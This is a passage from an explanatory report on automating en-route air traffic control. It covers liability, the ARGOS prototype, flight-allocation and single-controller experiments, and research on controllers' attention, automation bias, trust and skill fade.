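Rough arithmetic supports the claim about human limits. An average sector holds 10 to 15 aircraft, so twice the traffic would mean 20 to 30. At two seconds each, checking 30 aircraft takes a minute, the longest that SKYbrary's scanning method lets a controller leave any aircraft unattended. The controller would have no time left to solve conflicts. Providers could split the sector, but each half would need its own controllers, and Europe is already short of them.

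But the same arithmetic weakens the case for a human fallback. If a sector has more traffic than one person can control, the controller can't take over all of it when the automation fails. Villegas more or less concedes this. He expects the job to be easier in normal operation but harder when something goes wrong, because the controller will have more traffic and a more complex situation to sort out.

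The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) wants to rule that situation out. Its *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) sets out two policies. Providers should use AI only to support decisions and never to replace the controller's own, and controllers who are responsible for decisions should always be able to manage their airspace safely if the tools fail. The first policy would permit the Master Plan's levels 0 to 2 and exclude AI at levels 3 and 4.

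Applied strictly, the policy on failing tools would also limit traffic to what controllers can manage unaided, which would give up most of the extra capacity the industry wants from automation. However, IFATCA allows for backup systems when assessing whether controllers could step in. A system that failed gradually, handing back a few aircraft at a time, might therefore satisfy both IFATCA and the industry better than one that failed all at once.

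IFATCA also thinks controllers may not welcome being reduced to supervisors. It points out that working with a human colleague keeps people stimulated, and that replacing the colleague with an AI assistant would remove some of that stimulation. IFATCA did not co-sponsor CANSO's Assembly paper, although the federation representing air traffic safety technicians did.

### Who answers for a machine's clearance?

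According to the Master Plan, humans and automation will "share responsibility for ensuring safety and efficiency". It is unclear what this means after an accident, since nobody can sue or discipline software.

The question of who is responsible also arises for aircraft that would keep themselves apart automatically, without a controller on the ground. In a NASA paper on such aircraft, *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, Lacher, Wing and colleagues (2025) define accountability as the obligation to answer for an action taken or not taken. In their view, people can delegate the authority and responsibility to act to a machine, but accountability has to stay with people or organisations.

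On this reading, a level 3 system could have the authority to turn the northbound airliner, but a person or organization would still be responsible for the turn. That could be the controller overseeing the system, the provider that installed it or the company that built it.

The law does not settle who would be responsible. IFATCA writes that the existing legal framework for air traffic management covers personal fault, organisational liability and faulty design, but not the problems that arise when people and automated devices share a task. It asks whether liability for accidents could move from operators to technology companies, but does not answer. If it did move, courts would consider whether the product was defective instead of whether a person was careless, as they do today, and the rules of proof would change too. IFATCA accepts that each state's legal system will decide, so the same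 accident might lead to different outcomes in two neighbouring countries.

IFATCA holds that a controller's responsibility should shrink proportionately as automation increases and the controller becomes less able to intervene. This fits the Master Plan's table reasonably well, since the controller's authority in it falls from full to partial to limited. Under IFATCA's policy, controllers are also not responsible when an automated system's advice leads to a loss of separation. But these are a professional federation's policies, and they don't bind a judge.

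A controller who rejects the advice is in a worse position. If controllers ignore advice they think is wrong and the aircraft then come too close, IFATCA assumes that they will almost certainly be liable. Controllers who expect this have a reason to approve doubtful proposals, which would undermine level 2, where the controller's judgement is the safeguard. The proportional principle doesn't help either, because a level 2 controller keeps full authority.

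EASA's guidance might add to that pressure. As IFATCA summarises it, an AI system at these levels should handle a rejected proposal, and should detect poor decisions by its user when time is short and raise an alert. The alert could prevent an accident. But air traffic control systems record what controllers do, and a recording of a controller overruling both the advice and the alert would make that controller harder to defend in court.

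At levels 3 and 4, accusations against controllers are more likely to be about failing to notice something. Aviation follows a principle called just culture, under which staff should not be punished for honest mistakes but can be for gross negligence. IFATCA thinks that terms like these will need new definitions. It isn't clear whether missing an error made by a system designed to work silently is an honest mistake or gross negligence.

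A fair test of responsibility would consider what the overseer could realistically have done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for effective human oversight of AI in any field. Overseers must have the relevant information and be able to detect and interpret it. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and intervention must still be feasible. Gaube and colleagues warn that where these conditions are missing, an organisation can give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it.

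The mistaken right turn at level 3 is a borderline case by this standard. The information was on the screen and the controller could have corrected the turn, but might have had only 40 seconds to do so gently. A level 4 system that left its scope without raising an alert would fail the standard much more clearly, because the controller would have had little to detect.

Gaube and colleagues also use air traffic control as an example, and they divide oversight among several groups. Controllers and their shift supervisors watch the AI in real time, engineers and developers look for patterns of error over weeks or months, and compliance staff can demand changes or suspend a system. In their example, controllers exercise oversight each time they accept or override a suggestion. That describes level 2 well, but at level 4 there are no suggestions to accept, so more of the oversight would have to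 come from the engineers and compliance staff.

Legislation points towards human oversight but does not settle who is responsible when that oversight fails. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In its 2023 roadmap, written while the Act was still a proposal, EASA expected future aviation rules to extend such requirements to air traffic management.

Industry and governments both acknowledge the gap. A CATS paper published by CANSO calls for research into how to allocate responsibility, authority and accountability between human and digital actors. In a 2025 working paper, Latin American and Caribbean states asked ICAO to bring regulators and manufacturers together on the legal and ethical dilemmas of AI. IFATCA's *The future of Air Traffic Management* suggests that the failure to deal with liability may be the "biggest elephant in the room", and notes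 that ALIAS, a European research project, examined the question years ago.

Lacher and colleagues suggest moving accountability for their self-separating aircraft from pilots and controllers to the organisations that operate the aircraft. Regulators would set in advance a measurable standard of conflict management for those organisations to meet. The equivalent on the ground would be a provider that answers for whether its system performs as approved, with controllers answering only for what they had the time and information to do. IFATCA's 2025 paper proposed a more modest step, a policy requiring that controllers using AI know their duties and that accountability for each decision be clearly defined. IFATCA argues that controllers should be free not to use the tools until that happens.

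## Can controller and machine divide the aircraft between them?

Some researchers would divide the traffic rather than have the controller supervise the machine, so that the machine controls certain flights completely and the controller handles the rest by hand. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, calls this a constraint-based strategy, because the machine is highly automated but handles only some of the traffic. The more familiar function-based strategy raises the level of automation step by step for every flight. Controllers who still work some flights themselves should be less likely to lose their attention and skill than those who only watch. Dividing the traffic also means that each flight has one controller at a time, human or machine.

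Much of the work on this idea involves Eurocontrol's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which controls aircraft above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. The centre's developers built the ARGOS prototype, and its controllers took part in de Rooij's experiments.

### How ARGOS picks a clearance

According to Eurocontrol's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019), ARGOS began when someone at the centre wanted a system that could handle the traffic between one and three in the morning. The goal became full automation of easy traffic in ideal conditions.

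The developers had studied the centre's automation in 2017 and doubted that automating one task after another would ever lead to full automation. They also expected this approach to pass through a stage where people monitor a machine that makes most of the decisions. They chose instead to automate fully in a small, controlled setting and then widen it. In the slides *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx, the centre's head of development, compares this choice to the one facing makers of driverless cars.

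For each flight, ARGOS starts with the most efficient plan, in which the aircraft flies straight to its sector exit point and either climbs to its exit level as soon as possible or descends to it as late as possible. ARGOS compares that plan with the predicted paths of the other aircraft. If it finds a conflict, it tries an alternative, such as a heading or a later climb. The solution must also keep the aircraft inside the sector, fit it into the sequence at the exit point and avoid repeated changes to the instructions.

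The rules require a wider gap between aircraft the further ahead ARGOS predicts, to allow for prediction errors. Two aircraft need 5 nautical miles between them now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. The 2019 version required 5.5 miles at one minute and 6.5 miles at eight.

The two crossing airliners from the earlier example would be closest in about five minutes. If the margin grows steadily between those points, they would need to be roughly 7 miles apart. A 5-degree left turn by the northbound aircraft would leave 5.4 miles, which is legal, but ARGOS would reject it. The 10-degree turn would leave 8 miles and pass. The wider margin helps ensure separation in the instructors' sense, though the plan still relies on both aircraft flying roughly as predicted.

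ARGOS chooses clearances by hand-written rules of thumb, which fits the SESAR Joint Undertaking's view that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI. ARGOS uses machine learning in a supporting role, with models trained in advance to estimate climb rates and speeds from the aircraft type, airline, airports and temperature. Hawk also followed hand-written rules and still failed its safety exam, and no comparable exam for ARGOS seems to have been published.

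The developers also listed questions that ARGOS must be able to answer for a controller, including why an aircraft is on a heading instead of flying direct to its exit, why it hasn't started to climb, and what climb rate the machine assumed.

ARGOS would send its instructions by data link, a text-message connection between the ground and the cockpit. In place of a spoken read-back, the ground system would compare each instruction with data the aircraft sends back, such as the level the pilots have selected.

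### From proposals to a night shift without a controller

The centre plans for ARGOS to keep aircraft apart by itself in basic traffic and to support controllers in complex traffic, where they would still make all the decisions. Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that shows the conflict-free solutions, proposes the best ones and, in some conditions such as night traffic, carries them out. In a keynote for the centre, Santurbano described proposing solutions as the project's aim, with automatic instructions by data link to come later.

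The 2019 slides describe how the centre might operate in December 2028, with basic and complex situations in separate streams. That date is two years away, and the public evidence still shows only a prototype. Hendrickx presented version 2.19 in 2023 and intended to use the existing certification process. De Rooij wrote in 2025 that the centre was still developing its shared airspace and that fully autonomous control was not coming in the short term.

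The centre's review of 2025 (Eurocontrol, 2026) does not mention ARGOS, and the centre's director spoke only of exploring new technologies, including automation. The centre plans to recruit more than 100 student controllers over the coming years.

IFATCA had wondered whether liability would shift away from operators. According to Hendrickx, a legal study for ARGOS found that it would shift to organisations and manufacturers.

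### Which flights would controllers give away?

Giving a machine only the basic flights requires a definition of "basic". In 2019 the Maastricht centre was running an experiment that used a machine-learned model to work out which factors make a flight basic.

In *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), six controllers each worked a 90-minute simulation in which they were free to hand any flight to the machine, or take it back, at any time. All instructions went by data link, pilots received them without delay, and there was no wind. The researchers recorded every delegation and clearance, asked for a workload rating every three minutes, and gave the controllers questionnaires before and after.

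Each controller started with a different suggested division of the traffic. Some divided flights by how far they had to climb or descend, with 2,000 feet as the dividing line. Others gave the machine all the traffic in one sector, every flight, or none.

The controllers mostly ignored these suggestions. They gave the machine 78 percent of the flights on average, and individual averages ranged from 60 to 88 percent. They preferred to delegate aircraft that stayed level. Seventy percent of the flights that entered and left at the same level spent 95 percent of their time with the machine, compared with 50 percent of the flights that had to change level.

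All six said that people should handle complex climbs and descents. Three rejected the division by sector outright because they thought the choice should depend on the situation, not the aircraft's location. Four liked starting with every flight under their own control, which let them choose when to delegate, for example once an aircraft had finished turning and climbing. Five liked starting with everything automated, provided the machine worked well and they could take over at any moment.

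The controllers prefer to delegate level flights, but 80 percent of the traffic at Maastricht climbs or descends. A machine that handled only level flights would get about a fifth of the aircraft, and the easiest ones. In the 1990s, researchers proposed grouping problem-free flights separately, but this saved little work because controllers already give such flights little attention. To reduce controllers' workload much, the machine has to handle flights that need instructions, which controllers are less willing to delegate.

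To study what makes a flight complex, De Rooij then showed controllers real traffic pictures with one extra flight added and asked them to rate that flight's complexity. Their ratings differed in the middle of the scale, but they reliably agreed on which flights were very easy or very hard. A system might therefore not need adjusting to each controller.

The ratings depended mostly on how the flight might interact with others. An airliner cruising at 35,000 feet is basic in an empty sky but complex when another aircraft is about to cross its path, so a flight can change category halfway through a sector. Finck warns against transferring aircraft between controller and machine without notice, so a system that reclassified flights often could create a lot of extra work.

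### When a delegated flight meets a manual one

The hardest cases are mixed conflicts, in which the machine controls one aircraft and a person controls the other. In the six-controller simulation, the machine kept its own flights apart from each other. In a mixed conflict, the controller had to solve the problem by hand or delegate the manual flight to the machine as well.

The controllers seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had delegated. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) suggest that these flights were no longer part of the controllers' mental picture, so a conflict between a delegated flight and one they still controlled could surprise them.

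The researchers watched two Maastricht controllers work for two hours each, combined their observations with earlier studies, and drew flowcharts of how controllers detect and solve conflicts.

Controllers check aircraft in pairs. They compare levels first, then directions, and consider speeds only if the pair might still come too close. When they find a conflict, they decide whether to act now or wait and see. If they act, they look for a familiar solution and work out a new one only if none fits. They also have to check that the solution won't create another conflict. That requires up-to-date knowledge of the surrounding traffic, so a controller may have to look up every nearby flight delegated to the machine before giving an instruction.

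De Rooij later tried to measure how demanding these steps were by showing controllers simplified traffic pictures, but this was difficult because experienced controllers take shortcuts and do several steps at once. The flowcharts therefore describe the work reasonably well, but they can't yet predict how much longer a mixed conflict takes.

The crossing airliners show how such a conflict might play out. Suppose the machine controls the eastbound aircraft and the controller has the northbound one. De Rooij and colleagues list several ways to solve the conflict:

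- The controller solves it, by turning the northbound aircraft 10 degrees left or by giving that aircraft to the machine too.
- The machine proposes a solution. It either waits for approval or goes ahead unless the controller objects in time. Any proposal that affects the controller's own aircraft should need approval.
- The machine steers its own aircraft around the other. Here, turning the eastbound aircraft 10 degrees left would leave 8 miles between them. With only one aircraft to move, though, the machine will sometimes miss a better solution.

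The choice matters most when the controller and the machine act at once. A controller could also solve this conflict by turning the northbound aircraft 20 degrees right, so that it passes in front with 7.5 miles to spare. The machine could safely turn the eastbound aircraft 10 degrees left instead, but if both turns were made at once, the two aircraft would come within 2.4 miles of each other. De Rooij and colleagues note that controllers may prefer to solve mixed conflicts themselves, so that the machine's instructions don't interfere with their plan.

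De Rooij's final and most realistic experiment compared a scheme that divided flights by how they interacted with others against a simpler one based on traffic flows. Controllers preferred the interaction-based scheme, which also brought small gains in efficiency. De Rooij concluded that there would be fewer mixed conflicts if the machine could issue the same instructions as a controller and had the same understanding of the agreements with neighbouring sectors.

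Dividing the flights reduces supervision but doesn't end it. In the Delft concept, the controller would control about a fifth of the traffic, based on the simulation's figures, but remain responsible for every flight in the sector, including the delegated ones.

The Maastricht developers concede that the controller would be "barely in the loop" for basic flights. They argue that executive controllers already do not follow every aircraft all the time, and that ARGOS could bring them back into the loop when necessary. But present practice is more limited than this suggests. De Rooij and colleagues describe controllers letting a flight skip their sector, so that the next sector takes it early, but only when the flight is clear of all other traffic. A machine would take flights whose paths might still cross those of the controller's flights.

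### One controller with six tools

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested a different arrangement, in which one controller does the work of both the executive and the planner with more help from software. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) reports on simulations from autumn 2023 with seven controllers from Germany and Austria, who had an average of 8.6 years' experience in the job.

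The experiment had a 2 by 2 within-subject design. The same controllers worked in pairs with a conventional system and alone with the new tools, each at 40 and 80 percent of the sector's declared capacity, which is the most traffic the provider allows into it. The researchers stopped at 80 percent because the controllers didn't know the Maastricht sector or the system. They analysed 47 minutes of each one-hour run.

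One tool highlighted aircraft that would be in conflict within five minutes, and another accepted requests from neighbouring sectors if they caused no conflict. A third generated a conflict-free path when the controller asked for one. The others were a timeline of aircraft about to leave the sector, a map of expected traffic density, and sounds that signalled events such as a new arrival. The controller still chose and issued the clearances.

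| Average per run | Pair, 40% traffic | Alone, 40% traffic | Pair, 80% traffic | Alone, 80% traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation infringements | 0.25 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Aircraft leaving at the wrong level | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Controller's radio speaking time | 6.6 minutes | 48 seconds | 10.1 minutes | 55 seconds |

The pairs had seven separation infringements in 11 runs, and the lone controllers had none in 14. Hunger and colleagues think the conflict highlighting probably helped, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had told the people playing pilots and neighbouring controllers not to correct mistakes, so there were more errors than in real operations.

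The lone controllers also had different equipment from the pairs. They could send common instructions to every aircraft by data link, while the pairs relied mainly on the radio. Hunger and colleagues consider data link the main reason for the results and say it would help today's two-person teams too. A pair with data link and the same tools might have done as well or better. Because the experiment didn't test such a pair, it can't show that the second person is unnecessary.

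The simulated pilots also answered text messages about as quickly as radio calls, but the usual response time for data link today is two minutes. For the crossing airliners, that would take most of the three minutes available for a gentle turn, so the controller would have to use the radio.

The evidence on workload is mixed. Controllers rated their workload at 2.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, with no significant difference between working alone and in a pair. They answered the rating prompts about 20 percent faster when alone, which could mean they were less busy, or that the pairs were talking to each other. In questionnaires, however, they reported a slightly higher workload when alone.

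Lone controllers did slightly worse at 40 percent traffic, when they had time to spare. More aircraft left the sector at the wrong level, although this difference wasn't significant either. The highlighting tool didn't cover exit levels, which the planner is responsible for checking. A planner does many such small checks, and designers can easily miss one when they turn the role into software.

The effects on efficiency were small. Total flight distance fell by 0.04 percent in heavier traffic and rose by 0.01 percent in lighter traffic. Estimated fuel use fell by 1.2 percent in heavier traffic and rose by 2.2 percent in lighter traffic, but the researchers suggest that differences between individual controllers may explain the rise. The paper also claims a potential 40 percent gain in cost efficiency, but this is a theoretical calculation that leaves out the cost of the technology.

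### DLR's path to a digital colleague

Working alone with better tools is one step in a longer DLR plan. Finck describes a version for flight-centric control, which removes sector boundaries and gives each controller a set of aircraft to follow through the whole airspace. From today's teams, the plan has four stages:

1. Two controllers work together with better decision tools.
2. One controller works alone with those tools.
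3. One controller works with a digital controller, which does simple tasks without asking for approval but shows everything it does on the screen.
4. The digital controller works independently, and the human sees only the aircraft assigned to them.

Finck considers stages 1 and 2 validated, based on simulation campaigns that included Hungarian airspace. Stage 3 is next, but he doesn't expect it soon.

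The main difficulty with dividing the aircraft is whether the controller has to check the digital controller's decisions. Checking them would bring back much of the workload from stage 2, but leaving them unchecked would raise the unsettled question of liability again. Data link is another obstacle because the current version can send only one manoeuvre at a time, with long delays and many errors. A better version is still under development.

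Stage 4 hides the machine's aircraft from the controller entirely. That would reduce clutter, since merging six sectors could put 60 to 90 aircraft on one screen. But the Delft research found that controllers already lose track of delegated flights they can see, and stage 4 would make it even harder to understand a conflict with one of them.

Flight-centric control has a way to prevent two controllers from acting on the same conflict. An algorithm calculates which aircraft a solution would disturb least and makes that aircraft's controller responsible for solving the conflict, while the others only watch. If a person and a machine both followed this rule, the crossing airliners would not turn into each other's paths.

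### Eleven hours without an infringement

The 14 runs with a lone controller add up to about 11 hours of traffic. Even if lone controllers let two aircraft come too close once every four hours on average, a rate no provider would accept, they would have about a one in 16 chance of getting through 11 hours without an infringement. Maastricht handled 1.8 million flights in 2025 and recorded no significant safety events. A few hours in a simulator can show that a concept is workable and reveal obvious flaws, but they can't show that it is as safe as Maastricht's existing operation.

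Participants in short trials also rely on skills that the new arrangement might not maintain. The DLR participants had spent years handling every kind of flight by hand. Controllers who had always left the easy traffic to a machine might manage the difficult traffic less well, and a trial of a few days can't detect that. Hendrickx expects automation to free up time for simulator training, but it is unclear how much would make up for the lost practice.

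Hunger and colleagues leave weather, wind and military activity for later work, and they did not test how lone controllers cope when the support tools fail. A failure would be especially hard to handle in a sector divided between controller and machine. If the sector held 15 aircraft and the controller had delegated flights at the average rate in the Delft simulation, the machine would be controlling about 12 of them, and its failure would return all 12 to the controller at once. When one controller takes over from another today, a colleague spends a minute or two pointing out the flights that need attention. A machine that had just failed might not be able to give that briefing.

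## What happens to attention and skill when a machine does the controlling?

If a machine controlling a dozen aircraft failed, the controller who took over would need every skill of the job at once. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why automation tends to leave people in that position. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where operators who had run a process by hand were starting to watch a computer run it.

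Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

Operators who only monitor an automatic system get no practice in taking over from it. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who spends long enough monitoring may become a beginner again. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how to control a process only by trying things and seeing the results. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they should be more skilled than usual and less busy.

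An operator who has only been watching also knows too little about the current state of the process. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act immediately has no time to do this and must decide with very little information.

Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions an "impossible task". When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why the operator should overrule the computer when they disagree.

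She also expected some of the damage to appear late, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had experience of running it by hand, but their successors would not.

Bainbridge based these claims on other people's experiments and on plants she knew of. Researchers have since tested the claims about attention several times on working controllers, but they have done much less testing of the claims about lost skill.

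### Losing the picture without noticing

In the 1990s the FAA was planning for "Free Flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart while controllers monitored. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, tested how this would affect controllers. Sixteen controllers from 12 American en-route centres each worked four half-hour simulations. In two, they controlled the traffic as usual. In the other two, they watched while the aircraft flew conflict-free routes by themselves. They worked under each arrangement once with a new aircraft every two minutes and once with one every minute.

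To measure situation awareness, the researchers rang the controller's landline about every five minutes with a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher or which would reach a certain point first. A slow answer suggested a weak grasp of the traffic. Controllers took longer to answer when they were monitoring. Heavier traffic slowed their answers sharply when they were monitoring but made no difference when they were in control. After each run, they had to put the aircraft labels back in place on the screen, and they placed more of them correctly if they had been controlling.

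The controllers did not notice the difference. In questionnaires, they rated their awareness as equally good in both roles and monitoring as less work. The number and length of their glances hardly changed, and their scanning was, if anything, more orderly when they monitored. A supervising controller who has lost track of the traffic may therefore not realize it, and an instructor watching the controller's eyes might not notice either.

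The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers kept the monitoring instructions vague and gave the monitors no conflicts to catch. In a 2001 experiment by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman that did include conflicts, professional controllers (14 or 18, depending on the account) either controlled simulated traffic or watched it and clicked a button when they saw a conflict coming. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of the study, reports that controllers missed 65 percent of the conflicts in heavy traffic, with an average of 17 aircraft, and 15 percent in moderate traffic, with 11. The number they missed did not differ significantly between controlling and watching.

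Controllers flagged the conflicts they detected an average of 251 seconds ahead when they were in control and 197 seconds ahead when they were monitoring. Monitoring made them almost two minutes slower in heavy traffic but no slower in moderate traffic.

For the two crossing airliners, the gentle 10-degree turn has to start nearly two minutes before the aircraft come too close. A controller who spots the conflict 251 seconds ahead has about 2 minutes 20 seconds to start the turn. A monitor who spots it two minutes later has about 20 seconds, and would probably need a sharper turn.

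People who only watch a process are slower and worse at detecting trouble and taking over than people who control it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It also affects non-professionals. General Aviation News (2009) reported an experiment in which Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. When the system failed, those who had worked with more automation were less able to detect collisions.

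One explanation is that people remember what they do better than what someone else does for them. Willems and Truitt cite laboratory studies showing this, and a suggestion by another researcher, Hopkin, that controllers need something to do to stay in the loop. But they also cite experiments that point the other way. When researchers took away the paper strips controllers used to record each flight, the controllers had less to do, and their thinking stayed as good or improved. Less activity can help if the lost work was only clerical, but a controller has to understand the traffic to give a clearance.

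*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the evidence as mixed on whether a middle level of automation can keep controllers involved while still saving them work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment that helps explain why. Thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with occasional failures. In normal conditions, they performed best when the machine carried out the actions. When it failed, the people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Letting the machine choose between options did less harm, since workload fell and awareness rose.

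At level 2 of the European Master Plan, the controller approves each solution and the automation then sends it to the aircraft. If this experiment's result holds for controllers, sending instructions may be the riskier step to automate, even though it seems clerical, because recovery suffered when participants no longer did that part. However, the participants were not necessarily controllers, and approving a clearance may keep a person more involved than the experimental task did.

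### Watching for something that rarely happens

Loss of vigilance is a separate problem, because a controller who knows the traffic perfectly at the start of a shift can still stop noticing things after watching for long enough. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. She concluded that rare faults can only be detected by an alarm, which raises the question of who would notice if the alarm broke. Making people write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without taking them in.

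The limit may be less strict than that. Willems and Truitt found that most studies of radar and sonar operators showed a decline only after a long time, such as two hours. At least one study found it much sooner, and the amount of traffic can also affect it. Their own runs lasted 30 minutes, with a new aircraft every minute or two, so tiredness from watching probably explains little of their controllers' loss of awareness.

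Controllers today scan for one or two hours at a stretch, but they are also talking, deciding and checking. An automated sector would leave them with longer periods with little to do. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a review of human factors in air traffic control, treats too little work as a concern as well as too much.

A European project called MINIMA tried to detect falling vigilance as it happened. *Evaluation Results* (Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) describes how 15 Italian controllers monitored a busy simulated approach area with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute run. Aircraft agreed their arrival paths with the ground system automatically, and the controllers were to step in only for conflicts or emergencies, which were few. Software estimated the controllers' vigilance from brain activity recorded by scalp electrodes. In one condition,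 when vigilance fell, the software guided the controller's attention or handed back automated tasks.

According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *MItigating Negative Impacts of Monitoring high levels of Automation*, the tool detected drops in vigilance and then raised it. That supports the idea that doing some of the work keeps people alert. But the researchers aimed to anticipate out-of-the-loop episodes rather than provoke them, so the trial doesn't show how well a controller whose attention had lapsed would take over from a failed machine. The equipment also needs to be more comfortable before anyone could wear it for a whole shift.

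### Believing the machine

Even an alert controller who knows where every aircraft is can make a mistake by trusting a bad automated recommendation. The tendency to trust automation too much, called automation bias, worried members of Congress when the FAA introduced its SMART planning tool.

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested how experienced controllers performed with a tool that detected conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment the tool was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second the tool was sometimes wrong, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

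For her doctoral thesis, *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management*, Metzger (2001) ran three simulations and recorded where controllers looked. The conflict between aircraft was on the same screen whether they used an automated tool or worked by hand, but they did worse with an unreliable tool than without one. Metzger concluded that their eye movements could explain this. The problem therefore seems to lie partly in how people divide their attention when a tool is helping, and not just in their decision to believe it.

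Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable tool than by hand, but that their performance dropped significantly with an imperfect one. They did slightly worse when the tool tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms, though this was only a marginal trend. The trend is plausible because a false alarm draws the controller's attention to two aircraft that are safe, whereas a missed conflict gives the controller no reason to look.

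Approving a machine's proposals one after another can also cause "approval fatigue", which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* among people who oversee AI programs in other kinds of work. After approving many requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They argue that supervising such systems wears down the abilities that supervision needs.

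Too little trust also causes problems. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made every decision and then also had to check the computer. A level 2 controller could make either mistake, approving proposals without really checking them or working out every solution independently, which would save no effort.

### How controllers learn where a tool goes wrong

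Controllers do not seem to simply believe or ignore their conflict alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 real-world alerts and found that 47 percent were false. They found no sign of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm that is often wrong. Centres with more false alerts did not have more unanswered or late-answered true ones, or more losses of separation. Controllers had often started to act before the alert went off.

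False alerts still cause problems for controllers. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, studied a short-term conflict alert for which experts classified 99.9 percent of the events as false. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73 percent said these alerts increased their workload and 38 percent said they reduced their situation awareness. The second figure may be too low, because the FAA experiment showed that controllers are poor judges of their own awareness.

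For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed and interviewed controllers in two UK operations rooms. They found that controllers learn which situations a tool handles badly and take more care in those, rather than trusting or distrusting the tool as a whole. This is known as calibrating trust.

The controllers judge when to trust a tool by remembering cases in which it misled them or a colleague, and by using what they know about how it works. When in doubt, they compare it with another tool. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone for a decision. A controller whom Procter and Rouncefield interviewed for their earlier study estimated that one tool was "spot on" 90 percent of the time, and described watching the remaining cases more carefully after having "been caught out here before". Colleagues on the same shift pattern also swap tips about which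 features to use and why.

These findings suggest that a tool doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, an experiment with 24 participants, reaches a similar conclusion about tools that also suggest how to resolve a conflict. The simulations in which imperfect tools made controllers perform worse lasted hours at most, while working controllers have years to learn a tool's weak spots.

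But controllers in the UK study and the alert study were still controlling the aircraft. They could compare the tool's output with their own view of the traffic, and the controllers Wickens and colleagues studied acted early because they had already seen the problem. Their good record with faulty alerts is weaker evidence about people who have handed the traffic over than about people who use tools.

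### Which skills fade

Pilots work with automation for years, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI affects human expertise, calls aviation research the best-established guide to what automation does to skill. It cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots' manual skills remained largely intact. However, the pilots got worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more.

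Pilots' skill at flying by hand seems to last, which partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to fade, especially fine adjustment and timing. The same pattern would help controllers less, because their manual skills are mostly speaking on the radio and entering data. A controller returning to live traffic might speak and type as fluently as ever but be slower to see a conflict or choose a solution to it. SKYbrary describes finding the conflict as the hard part, so the skills at greatest risk would be the ones the job depends on most.

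The evidence from medicine is disputed. In a study by Budzyń and colleagues, experienced specialists found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI before they began to use it routinely, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Critics point out that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the result, and that other measures did not fall significantly.

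There is even less evidence about controllers. No controllers have yet spent years working with a machine that resolves conflicts for them, so nobody can measure what they would have lost. The simulations don't provide this evidence either, because the controllers in them were still relying on skills they already had, as Bainbridge described. Those in the FAA study had been fully qualified for an average of 9.3 years and had worked live traffic for nearly all of the previous 12 months.

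There has been much more concern about automation's effect on controllers' skills than data on it. Eurocontrol already had a framework in 2004 for predicting how automation would change the skills controllers need. Procter and Rouncefield cite more recent warnings that purely supervisory work could wear down skills, including 2025 guidance by Smith, Roth and colleagues on bringing AI into FAA systems. They connect these warnings to the rule that UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their permission to work a sector. The rule is based on the assumption that the skill fades without use, but it dates from a time when controllers spent their hours on position controlling traffic themselves.

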